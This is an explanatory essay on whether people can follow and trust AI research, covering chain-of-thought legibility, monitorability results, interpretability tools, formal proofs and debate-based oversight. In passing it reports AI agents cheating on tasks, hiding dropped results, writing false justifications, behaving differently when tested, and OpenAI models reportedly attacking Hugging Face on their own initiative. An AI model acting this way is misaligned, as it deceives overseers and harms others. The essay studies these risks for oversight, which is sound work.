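Capability still affects what a system can do within a given form. A grandmaster would learn nothing from a weak chess program, and a stronger mathematical model could write longer and harder proofs as well as elegant ones. The cases are also few and come from very different fields, and a beautiful one-page proof attracts more attention than an ugly 300-page one. A cleaner test would be to give the same problems to increasingly capable models, ask each for the same kind of written argument, and measure how long experts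 take to follow it.

Developers therefore have some control over how hard their AI's research is to understand, since they can ask for explicit methods and reject any that aren't. They lose whatever the unreadable methods would have added. That loss may be small, as the August results on complexity suggest, or large enough to tempt a company that is behind its competitors. Even when developers demand a written argument, a clear account of a method need not show how the AI arrived at it. This hardly matters for a proof, which mathematicians can check line by line, but it matters much more for a judgement about whether a model is safe, because a reviewer may want to know what else the AI considered and why it rejected it.

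## Can people follow the reasoning of AI researchers?

Suppose an agent tests a new training method on twelve sets of questions about honesty. The method works on three, and the agent writes a clear paper about those three. Every number in the paper is correct, but a reviewer would judge it very differently if she knew about the other nine. The agent may have had a good reason to drop them, such as a fault in the questions. To find out, she needs to see the agent's reasoning, and the obvious place to look is its chain of thought.

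The experiment's logs would show that the agent ran all twelve tests, but an agent can take the same action for a good or a bad reason. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that when a model does poor safety research, its actions alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or wasn't trying. In Anthropic's August study, agents often revealed their cheating by writing down what they were doing.

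A chain of thought may not show a reviewer how an agent reached its conclusion, for one of three reasons. She may be unable to read it. She may read it easily but learn the wrong reasons, because it leaves out or misstates what led to the conclusion. Or the agent may have done the important reasoning without writing it down.

### Unreadable reasoning

Bronson Schoen reads models' reasoning at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of a podcast interview with him, lists words that became far more common in models' reasoning as training went on, including "craft", "vantage", "illusions" and "marinade". Schoen estimates that these words have roughly their normal meaning about a third of the time, and he can't tell what they mean the rest of the time. A model might write "disclaimer illusions" in the middle of a maths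 problem and then carry on calculating.

His explanation is that nothing pushes the reasoning towards standard English, so models develop a shorthand, much as people do in notes to themselves. A human researcher's notebook can be just as cryptic, but a colleague can ask her what she meant. According to Schoen, a model asked why it kept writing "illusions" will deny using the word.

This is one reader's estimate about a few odd words, so it doesn't show how much reasoning is unreadable overall. *CLORE* (2026), a study of how to make reasoning more efficient, measures this by asking three AI models what percentage of a solution to a maths problem is illegible or irrelevant, and averaging their answers. It tells the models that a solution can reach the correct answer through illegible reasoning. The measure is rather crude because it counts readable digressions together with gibberish.

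*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) adds a more practical test, in which a weaker model gets the first part of a stronger model's reasoning and has to continue it. The study also measures length, repetition and changes of direction, partly because long-winded reasoning is harder for weak models to oversee.

Researchers can also test whether the model needed the unreadable passages by deleting them and making it answer from what is left. A reviewer can probably ignore the passages if the model does just as well without them, but if it does much worse, she has missed part of the real argument.

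### Readable but misleading reasoning

In April 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave two models test questions with hints about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a report in the Brazilian magazine Exame. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

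Something similar could happen in research without any intent to deceive. Suppose a team leader's instructions mention that she expects a method to work. The agent concludes that it does and gives a reasonable argument from the data. If her expectation swayed the agent but its reasoning never mentions this, a reviewer could check every step of the argument without discovering her influence.

The 25% figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of reasoning is false, and both models are now old. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava disputed the measure in July 2026, showing that a hint can influence the written steps even if the model never names it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures.

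Misleading reasoning can do more harm than no reasoning. Exame also describes a simulated security exercise by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one OpenAI model checked records of another's actions. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read the other model's full reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained the increase or said how many records the comparison covered, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The institute warns that related models may miss similar problems.

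In OpenAI's broader set of tests, monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions. So reading the reasoning usually helps, but a plausible explanation can sometimes lead a checker to dismiss a justified suspicion. A human reviewer could guard against this by judging the experiment from its records before reading the agent's reasons.

### Reasoning in numbers

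A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and does arithmetic on them in a series of layers. The numbers from the last layer determine which word comes next. The model can do some reasoning within these layers. When asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49 without writing out any steps. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) found 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers of the model.

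A model can only work out so much in one pass through its layers, a limit researchers call its "depth" (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). To solve a harder problem, the model writes down an intermediate result and reads it back as input for the next step. The main reason to expect a chain of thought to be informative is that the model can't solve hard problems without one.

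Looped Transformers reduce the need for written reasoning by sending numbers through the same block of layers several times before producing a word. Each pass can take the reasoning further, but its output is a list of numbers, which researchers sometimes call "neuralese". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future ...*, reports that such models have matched standard ones in studies while using 50% to 90% less computing power.

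In September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that week. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stayed legible. Several safety experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about other companies going further. Companies have incentives to do so, because looping is cheaper and hidden reasoning is harder for competitors to copy. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping reasoning readable.

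### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

Whatever the effect of looping, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, acknowledges that the model's "monitorability" is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitorability is how well a monitor can work out the relevant facts about a model's behaviour from what the monitor can see, such as the model's reasoning.

To measure this, OpenAI has Astra do a task and a second model answer a question about what Astra did. For example, the monitor might have to judge whether a hint influenced Astra's answer, which steps it took in a maths problem, or whether it was trying to cheat on a coding task. The score combines two rates:

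Score = share of positive cases the monitor catches × share of other cases it correctly clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72. One that accuses everybody scores zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor saw only the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter reasoning, which was sometimes almost empty and often left out the evidence a monitor needed. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed, though not on every test. On some health questions, adding a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but the reasons it gave seemed unrelated to that opinion. So Astra's reasoning was mostly less complete, and in a few settings also less faithful. Its actions, however, were easier to interpret than Sol's.

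According to OpenAI, the AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task Astra can manage without writing out a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer the model in that mode, but the result suggests that reviewers can be less confident that difficult work will leave a written record.

These results are less hopeful than those of OpenAI's earlier study, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which found that longer reasoning was easier to monitor and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did little harm to monitorability. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor in Astra too, but that is little help if new models write less. This finding also complicates attempts to measure legibility, since one of them counts short reasoning as more legible. In the honesty example, a three-line chain of thought would be very easy to read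 but might not mention the nine discarded tests.

OpenAI's explanations for the decline are not entirely settled. In September, the company was quite confident that changes in architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over what it writes in its reasoning. But Inc. Russia, a business publication, reports that a later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra linked less visible reasoning to architecture, as well as to capability, training methods and pressure to save computing power. The two findings concern slightly different things and could both be right, but it is too early to rule out architecture as a cause.

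Developers have some control over how much a model reasons. The earlier OpenAI study found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computing power this requires a "monitorability tax". Using that extra power seems more reasonable for research that a safety assessment depends on than for millions of everyday chatbot requests.

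OpenAI released Astra because its alignment tests had improved overall. The company says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond some limit without new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations. It also concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

### Why grading the reasoning could spoil it

During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work. Developers could try to improve the model's reasoning by letting the grader read the chain of thought too and lower the score for anything suspicious.

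Suppose a grader lowers an agent's score whenever the agent writes in its chain of thought that it has dropped inconvenient results. Training can raise the score equally by making the agent keep those results, as the developers want, or by making it drop them without saying so. After enough of this training, a chain of thought with no such admissions would be much weaker evidence of good research.

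Developers avoid this direct pressure by rewarding only the final output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that the reasoning may then contain information that training explicitly rewards models for leaving out of their answers.

OpenAI tries to keep automated graders from scoring the chain of thought, but found that they had accidentally done so in some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. It published an analysis of the consequences. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organisation, examines the evidence that this didn't damage monitorability and mostly agrees with OpenAI. For Astra, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there was no significant direct pressure of this kind.

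Leaving the reasoning ungraded also has a drawback. If Schoen is right, models drift into private shorthand because nothing rewards them for writing clearly. But developers who correct the shorthand risk getting clear prose that no longer reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI says it is looking for ways to encourage monitorable reasoning in training without rewarding models for obscuring it. Until it finds one, a rough, ungraded chain of thought may be better evidence of how a model reached its answer than one trained to read well.

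### Reading words a model hasn't written

If some reasoning stays in numbers, researchers can try to translate the numbers. Gurnee and colleagues did this in July 2026 with a tool called the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change in one layer's numbers would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later on. They average this over a thousand varied prompts, so that the lens captures what the numbers generally dispose the model to say and not just what it is about to say in one context. The reading for a list of numbers h is:

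Word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

J is the average effect on the final layer. The norm step rescales the result, the model's own W converts final-layer numbers into a score for each word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a ranked list of words the model is, in effect, ready to produce.

In one test, the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8, and the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the numbers for "spider" with those for "ant", the answer changed to 6. The changed answer is much better evidence than the word's appearance alone, because it shows that the model was using the idea. Across 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

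A tool like this could show a reviewer things an agent never wrote down. Gurnee and colleagues found signs that a model had noticed a bug in code it was reading, and words such as "fake" when a model seemed to recognise a test. In a model trained to exploit the biases of an automatic scorer, the lens showed "reward" and "bias". If "bug" appeared just as the agent in the honesty example dropped nine sets of results, the reviewer would have somewhere to start looking. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the technique isn't limited to Anthropic's systems.

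But the lens leaves most of a model's activity unread. The part it can express in words never accounts for more than 10% of the variation in the internal numbers. That part has an outsized effect, though, so it doesn't follow that the lens misses 90% of the reasoning. When the researchers swapped only the readable part of an unspoken step, the answer changed in 61% of cases. Swapping everything else changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they also stopped the readable part from changing as a result.

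The gaps are mainly in what Gurnee and colleagues call automatic processing. When a model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke them in about the right place, but no character count appeared in the lens. The count appeared only when somebody asked for it or another calculation required it. Research taste might work similarly. An experienced agent could dismiss a result because it resembled thousands of earlier failures, and the lens might show no reason. That is speculation, but it concerns the kind of judgement that reviewers most want explained.

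The lens also finds only ideas that match a single unit of the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one. Its basic output is a list that doesn't show how the ideas connect, so a reviewer who sees "bias" can't tell whether the agent suspected the data, the scorer or its own method. The main experiments used short prompts for which the researchers already knew the missing step, but in new research nobody knows what it should be.

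### Research that runs for days

In one respect, the length of research projects makes an agent's reasoning easier to follow. A project that takes days involves far more steps than a model can work out in a single pass, so the agent has to write down plans, notes and intermediate results, and a reviewer can expect to find the broad course of the project there. Astra's reasoning was also easier to monitor when it was longer.

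Small judgement calls are less likely to appear in the chain of thought, because an agent may need only a moment to decide that a graph looks normal or that a failed run isn't worth repeating. Pfau objected to Leike that people can't check all such decisions. If the decisions are never written down, people can't check them even in the few cases they choose to examine closely. As models learn to do longer tasks without writing out their reasoning, larger decisions could also be missing from the chain of thought.

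The agents may also write far too much for a person to read. Suppose ten agents each write 50,000 words of reasoning a day for five days. One person reading 250 words a minute would need about 167 hours, or four working weeks, to read all 2.5 million words. A reviewer could search for particular decisions, but she would need to know which ones to look for.

Those decisions are harder to trace when several agents work together. One agent may abandon an idea because a second said it didn't work, and the second may have relied on a test run by a third. Each agent's chain of thought could be readable and faithful, yet none would contain the whole argument. The reviewer would have to follow the reasoning through all three records, and if one step was never written down, she might not be able to tell whether the team was right to reject the idea.

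Automatic monitoring can help with some of this. For long sessions, OpenAI has a monitor that can pause the work and prompt the user to look more closely, and users can inspect the model's actions. When the company replayed earlier cases of model misbehavior, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. But a monitor that detects forbidden actions may not stop an agent that has only drawn a bad conclusion from an experiment.

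The best example of reading reasoning across many agents is the investigation into a July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which several of OpenAI's models carried out on their own initiative. Peter Wildeford, of the AI Policy Network, told Kahn that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways that OpenAI and outside evaluators could work out what had happened. The investigators already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly when. A reviewer with many plausible research papers usually doesn't know this, so she would have to choose which reasoning to read without knowing whether any of it was flawed.

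## Can a safety method be trusted without being understood?

Suppose an AI researcher hands over a method for training honest models, and nobody can follow why it should work. The developers might still have a good reason to use it. People rely on many things they can't follow, usually on one of three grounds:

- A simple program has checked a formal proof. People still have to understand the statement that the proof establishes, and have reason to trust the program.
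- The method has a record of good results. People have to understand how the tests worked and whether the next case will resemble them.
- A reliable source vouches for it. People have to know how often the source has been right about similar questions, and what could make it go wrong.

People therefore still have to understand something, but it may be much simpler than the method.

### Proofs that nobody can read through

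In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken announced a proof of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. They supposed that some maps need five colours. The smallest such map would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. For each arrangement, a computer checked that a map containing it can be coloured with four colours if certain smaller maps can. Every map smaller than the smallest one that needs five colours can be coloured with four, so that map can't contain any of the arrangements and therefore can't exist. The computer ran for more than 1,000 hours, and nobody could repeat its work by hand.

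The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that a proof has to be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through it and see that it works. Nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem, so he thought mathematicians had accepted the theorem partly on the evidence of an experiment. He imagined Martian mathematicians who so admire a genius called Simon that they come to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof. People have better grounds for trusting computers than the Martians had for trusting Simon, but both rely on something besides the argument.

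People can also miss errors when they check a proof by hand. Appel and Haken had checked part of their proof of the four color theorem this way, and in 1981 a student who went through about 40% of that part found a significant error, which Appel and Haken later repaired.

Thomas Hales met the same objection in 1998 with his proof of the Kepler conjecture, which states that equal spheres can't be packed more densely than in the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with a huge amount of computation. Twelve referees spent about four years on it and reported that they were 99% certain it was right, but that they couldn't check all the computer calculations.

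Hales responded by rewriting the whole proof for proof assistants, which are programs that accept a step only if it follows from earlier steps by one of a few fixed rules. The part that does the checking can be small enough for experts to inspect, and it can check a proof found by any program, however complicated or untrusted. Georges Gonthier had completed a proof of the four colour theorem in this form by 2005. Hales and his collaborators finished theirs in 2014, after eleven years.

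AI has made this much faster. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that a model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

### A correct proof of the wrong property

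A proof checker guarantees that the stated theorem follows from the assumptions, but not that the theorem means what people want it to mean.

Suppose a company wants an agent to delete files only with a person's permission. A programmer writes the rule as:

For every deletion d, there is an approval a with time(a) < time(d)

The agent's program requests an approval when it starts and does nothing else until it gets one. Every deletion therefore comes after at least one approval, so the program satisfies the rule. This proof is correct, and a checker would accept a formal version of it.

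At 9:00, Maria approves the deletion of draft.txt. The agent deletes it at 9:01 and deletes the payroll records at 9:02. Both deletions came after an approval, so the agent hasn't broken the rule.

The programmer can add a condition:

For every deletion d, there is an approval a with time(a) < time(d) and file(a) = file(d)

This protects the payroll records. But if Maria approved the deletion of draft.txt on Monday and a colleague saves a new file under that name on Friday, the agent is allowed to delete the new file too. It is also allowed to replace the contents of any file with blanks, because the rule covers only deletion. Somebody had to think of these gaps, because the checker wouldn't have revealed any of them.

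Deletion and approval are also much easier to define than honesty. Researchers can prove some facts about neural networks, for example that small changes to a particular picture's pixels won't change the label a network gives it. But nobody has a formal definition of "this model tells the truth about its own work". If an AI researcher proposed one, people would have to judge whether it captured what they meant, which is a fuzzy task that is hard to supervise.

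Mathematicians disagree about a real case of this kind. On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies particle physics, exists as rigorous mathematics. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee later released a version in Lean, a widely used proof assistant.

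Peter Woit argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that this code proves only a weak kind of existence. Roughly, it shows that a series of approximations has a limit, but not that the limit has the properties it should. The official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes proofs that don't establish those properties. Woit is a harsh critic and the committee has affirmed the result, so the dispute may not be over. But he doesn't dispute any step in the proof, and no proof checker could settle whether he is right.

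### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts covering 372 groups of related results. An unreleased model wrote most of the manuscripts. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 groups and solutions to special cases for another 27%. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

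About 42% of the main results in the October release came with a complete proof in Lean. The rest had only a written argument, and OpenAI warned that some of these could be faulty. By contrast, the model had formalised all ten results that OpenAI published in August, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Four days after the October release, Leech and colleagues wrote that even for the 42%, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

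OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after their release because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct proofs and claims and to clarify assumptions. The company says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but other reports credit outside experts.

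Seventeen out of 722 is a low rate, but it includes only the errors people found almost immediately. Errors are also likely to be concentrated in the results without a Lean proof. Suppose 5% of the 372 main results, or about 19, are wrong. If the formal statements are right, the roughly 156 results with a complete Lean proof are correct, so all 19 errors must be among the other 216, where the error rate would be about 9%. The remaining results therefore don't become as trustworthy as the proved ones just because those passed a checker.

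Specialists found the papers difficult to read. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague had tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and told her it was so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin.

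By late November, mathematicians still disagreed about the quality of OpenAI's AI-generated papers. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Another mathematician called some of the texts AI slop, while a third thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better than earlier ones did.

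Dongryul Kim, a number theorist, said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical difficulties. But the proof is still unverified, and he doesn't know whether anyone understands it yet (72news.ru's *FT* (2026) relays his comments to the Financial Times). If the proof is wrong, any work he has based on it will need another justification.

### When the explanation doesn't match the proof

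People can get certainty from a formal proof and understanding from a written version only if the two are the same proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the formal Lean version of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof with the written one and found that they differ. For example, at one point the Lean proof takes a different factor out of an expression, then does not use a published result that the written proof cites.

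The team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice that the paper's proof and the Lean code didn't match, according to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs. So the result may well be correct, but a mathematician who studied the paper would have learned an argument that no program had checked.

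A mismatch between a proof and its explanation would be more serious in alignment research. Suppose an AI gives reviewers a machine-checked proof that a monitor catches a certain kind of error, along with a readable explanation. The reviewers find the explanation convincing and use it to decide where else the monitor will work. If the explanation describes a different argument from the one in the proof, the proof doesn't support their decision.

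The clearest case of certainty without understanding is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he and Claude had found it. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, and by the next day independent mathematicians had confirmed with several proof checkers that every step is valid. Alpöge doesn't fully understand the proof himself. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported his warning, in a footnote, that his summary of the parts Claude had worked out might make no sense.

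The proof is about as far from surveyable, in Tymoczko's sense, as a proof can be. Yet within days James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was 98 or 99% certain that it was correct, about as certain as Hales's referees were after four years. This is partly because people have much less left to check. Somebody must still confirm that the theorem at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis, but the hypothesis fits in a sentence, and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for more than a century. A safety claim could rarely be stated that briefly and with that much agreement about what it means.

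### Medicines and the evidence of results

Doctors have often used medicines before anyone knew how they worked. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane didn't work out how it reduces inflammation until 1971. If good results were enough to justify using aspirin, they might also be enough to justify using a training method.

Whether people can trust a safety method they don't understand depends largely on how they obtained the evidence for it. In a British trial of the antibiotic streptomycin, published in 1948, researchers randomly assigned 107 patients with severe tuberculosis to receive either the drug and bed rest or bed rest alone. Within six months, 4 of the 55 patients given the drug had died, compared with 14 of the 52 given only bed rest. People could see that the drug had helped without knowing how it worked. The two groups were alike apart from the treatment, so the difference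 was unlikely to have another cause. The researchers counted deaths, the outcome that mattered most, and future patients would have the same disease. If the drug had been harmful, the researchers would have found out without putting everyone with tuberculosis at risk.

Even this advantage mostly disappeared over the next few years, largely because the bacteria became resistant. Doctors discovered this because they kept following the patients, and they learned to give several drugs together.

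Trust in results can be badly misplaced when researchers measure a stand-in for the outcome they care about. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did suppress them, and the doctors thought they understood why this should help. But when an American trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

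An alignment benchmark is also a stand-in, and developers can't safely run the equivalent of the American trial to find out whether it is misleading. Unlike bacteria, models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and may behave differently because of it.

Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the usual 95% confidence level allows for a true failure rate of up to about 3/n. After a thousand clean tests, the system could still fail about once in every 333 uses. That may be acceptable for a minor failure, such as a chatbot flattering someone. To show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in a million uses, developers would need about three million clean tests, all in realistic conditions. Every copy of a model also has the same flaw, so thousands of copies could fail at once, whereas one patient's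 bad reaction to a drug doesn't cause another's.

### Relying on a source

Most people who take a medicine haven't read the trials. They trust a doctor, who trusts a regulator. That is reasonable because people can check whether doctors and regulators have been right before, and both can get into trouble when they are wrong.

An AI could earn trust in a similar way, but its record would have to include its failures. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model didn't solve as well as the ones it did. Suppose one model attempts 4,000 problems, correctly claims to have solved 372, and reports that it failed on the rest. Another claims to have solved all 4,000 but is right about only 372. A reader who sees only the 372 successes can't tell the two models apart, although a new claim from the first would deserve far more trust.

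Outsiders also need to be able to test the source of a result. OpenAI says that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating such claims as unverified until the company releases the model and other people can reproduce its results. An independent group of mathematicians advised OpenAI on the release but stressed that its participation didn't validate the results, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*.

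The source vouching for a safety method would often be the AI that invented it. The AI's track record would consist mostly of claims that people could check, so it wouldn't necessarily show that the AI is reliable about claims they can't check. Similarly, a doctor who is excellent at setting broken bones isn't necessarily a good judge of a new cancer drug. The safety method may also be meant partly to establish that the AI is reliable, in which case the AI's assurance adds little evidence that the method works.

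### Accepting only what people can follow

Developers could reject all three grounds and use only methods that people understand. Anthropic's August study went part of the way. Chen and colleagues made each agent explain its method in a short paper, which an AI monitor compared with the code. They also froze each paper under a permanent identifier and published it word for word alongside the results.

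A second monitor rejected methods whose code used benchmark data or copied answers from the agent or a larger model. Its approval covered only the exact code it had reviewed, so an agent that changed a line had to apply again. The scoring program accepted only approved code.

These rules resemble the registration of a medical trial, in which researchers state in advance what they will do. The comparison with the code also guards against the kind of mismatch Hansen's team found. But both monitors were AI models, and they checked whether the paper described the recipe accurately, not whether its explanation of why the recipe should work was true. A doctor in the 1980s could likewise have described accurately how to suppress irregular heartbeats while being wrong about why this would help patients.

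Another approach is to train models to write solutions that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, who also worked on the August study, tested this with colleagues at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They first found that when they trained a model only to get school maths problems right, people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes judging its solutions.

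They then set up a game between a strong model, the prover, and a weaker one, the verifier. The prover had to get the verifier to accept correct solutions in some rounds and wrong ones in others. The researchers then trained the verifier to tell the two apart, and repeated the process. Over time, the verifier became harder to fool. People became better at judging the solutions the prover wrote in its helpful role, but worse at judging those it wrote to mislead.

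The prover, which was trained to be legible, gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained purely to be correct. The experiment is old and used simple problems, so the gap might be very different for current models. The method also needs problems with known answers to train the verifier, and the most important questions in a safety assessment don't have known answers.

A later proposal, the decoupled prover-verifier game, is meant to avoid the loss of accuracy by training one model only to solve problems and another to translate the solutions, without changing the answers, into a form that is easy to check. This seems sensible, but it brings back the difficulty with the Navier–Stokes proof, because a translation can be clear and correct without reflecting how the first model reached its answer. That hardly matters for a maths problem, but it would matter if the answer were a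 judgement that a model is safe.

### Which claims could each ground support?

How much understanding people need depends on what they want to claim:

| Safety claim | What could be enough | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's program can't read the hidden test data | A formal proof | Whether the statement covers every way of getting at the data, and whether the real computer behaves as the proof assumes |
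| A training method makes a chatbot flatter users less | A record of results | Whether the tests resemble real conversations, and what else has changed |
| An agent has correctly summarised 1,000 routine experiment logs | A reliable source | Whether it has been accurate on similar logs, with some spot checks |
| A much more capable model isn't scheming | None of them alone | Whether the argument for believing it is sound |

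Proof works best for claims about ordinary software. In the August study, the operating system kept the hidden benchmarks out of the agents' reach, so Chen and colleagues didn't have to trust the agents to leave them alone. People can write down the properties of such a barrier precisely. Results are most useful as evidence about faults that are common enough to count and mild enough to survive. Trusting the source can be enough when a mistake would do little harm, or when people can check a sample of the source's work and the rest is of the same kind.

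The claim about scheming fits none of these descriptions. Nobody can state it as a theorem, developers can't safely run the test that would settle it, and no source has a record of being right about models like this one. Until people can follow an argument for the claim, the reasonable choice is not to rely on it.

Developers may be able to make some of these claims easier to support. If a proof established that a model's test environment had no connection to the outside world, they could give the model more realistic opportunities to misbehave and learn more from the results. Their lives would then depend on the wording of that proof, so somebody would have to check it for loopholes, as the programmer should have checked the rule about Maria's files.

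## Can AI help people keep up with the checking?

A person who has to check a proof's wording for loopholes could ask another AI to look for them. Leike's weaker claim, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating alignment research than at producing it, depends on this kind of help. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that let people supervise AI on work they can't judge unaided. Three of the main methods are having an AI critique the work, having two AIs debate each other, and dividing a hard question into easier ones.

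### One experiment, three kinds of help

Suppose an agent reports that a new training method makes a model more honest about its own work. The agent gave the model the same 200 impossible coding tasks before and after the training, and the share it falsely claimed to have finished fell from 30% to 5%. A reviewer has to judge whether this result supports the agent's conclusion.

Between the two tests, the agent added a sentence to the instructions warning that some tasks might be impossible. That warning alone could explain the improvement, but the reviewer could easily miss it because it is one line among thousands in the records.

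An AI critic would read the records and list possible problems. If it points to the added line, the reviewer can confirm the problem in a minute. If it lists 30 objections and most are trivial, she may not get to the one that matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems.

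In a debate, a second AI defends the experiment. It might reply that both tests included the warning. The critic then cites the instruction file from the first test, and the reviewer only has to read that file to see which AI is right.

The reviewer could also divide her question into smaller ones:

- Did both tests use the same tasks?
- Did both use the same instructions?
- Did the scoring program recognise false claims correctly?
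- Is the fall larger than chance would explain?
- Do the tasks resemble the work the model will really do?
- Would the method have the same effect on a much more capable model?

Different people or AIs could answer these questions separately. The question about instructions exposes the flaw, but only if somebody thinks to ask it. The last two questions need judgement, whether a person or an AI answers them.

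### Finding one wrong step in a million

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They proved that, in principle, a judge with limited abilities could watch two much more powerful AIs debate and settle questions far too complex for the judge to work through alone.

Suppose an argument has about a million steps and one of them is wrong. The defender claims that each half of the argument is correct. The critic picks the half with the error, the defender splits that half in two, and they repeat this until only one step is left. This takes 20 rounds, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and the judge can check the last step herself. If every step is correct, the critic has no error to find and loses. Developers could train both AIs by rewarding the winner, in the hope that honest arguments would win.

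But the critic has to know which half contains the error. The original proposal assumed that both debaters have unlimited computing power, which no real AI has.

 

With limited computing power, the critic can run into the obfuscated arguments problem, which the researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. The argument contains a flaw, and both debaters may even know this, but neither can find it.

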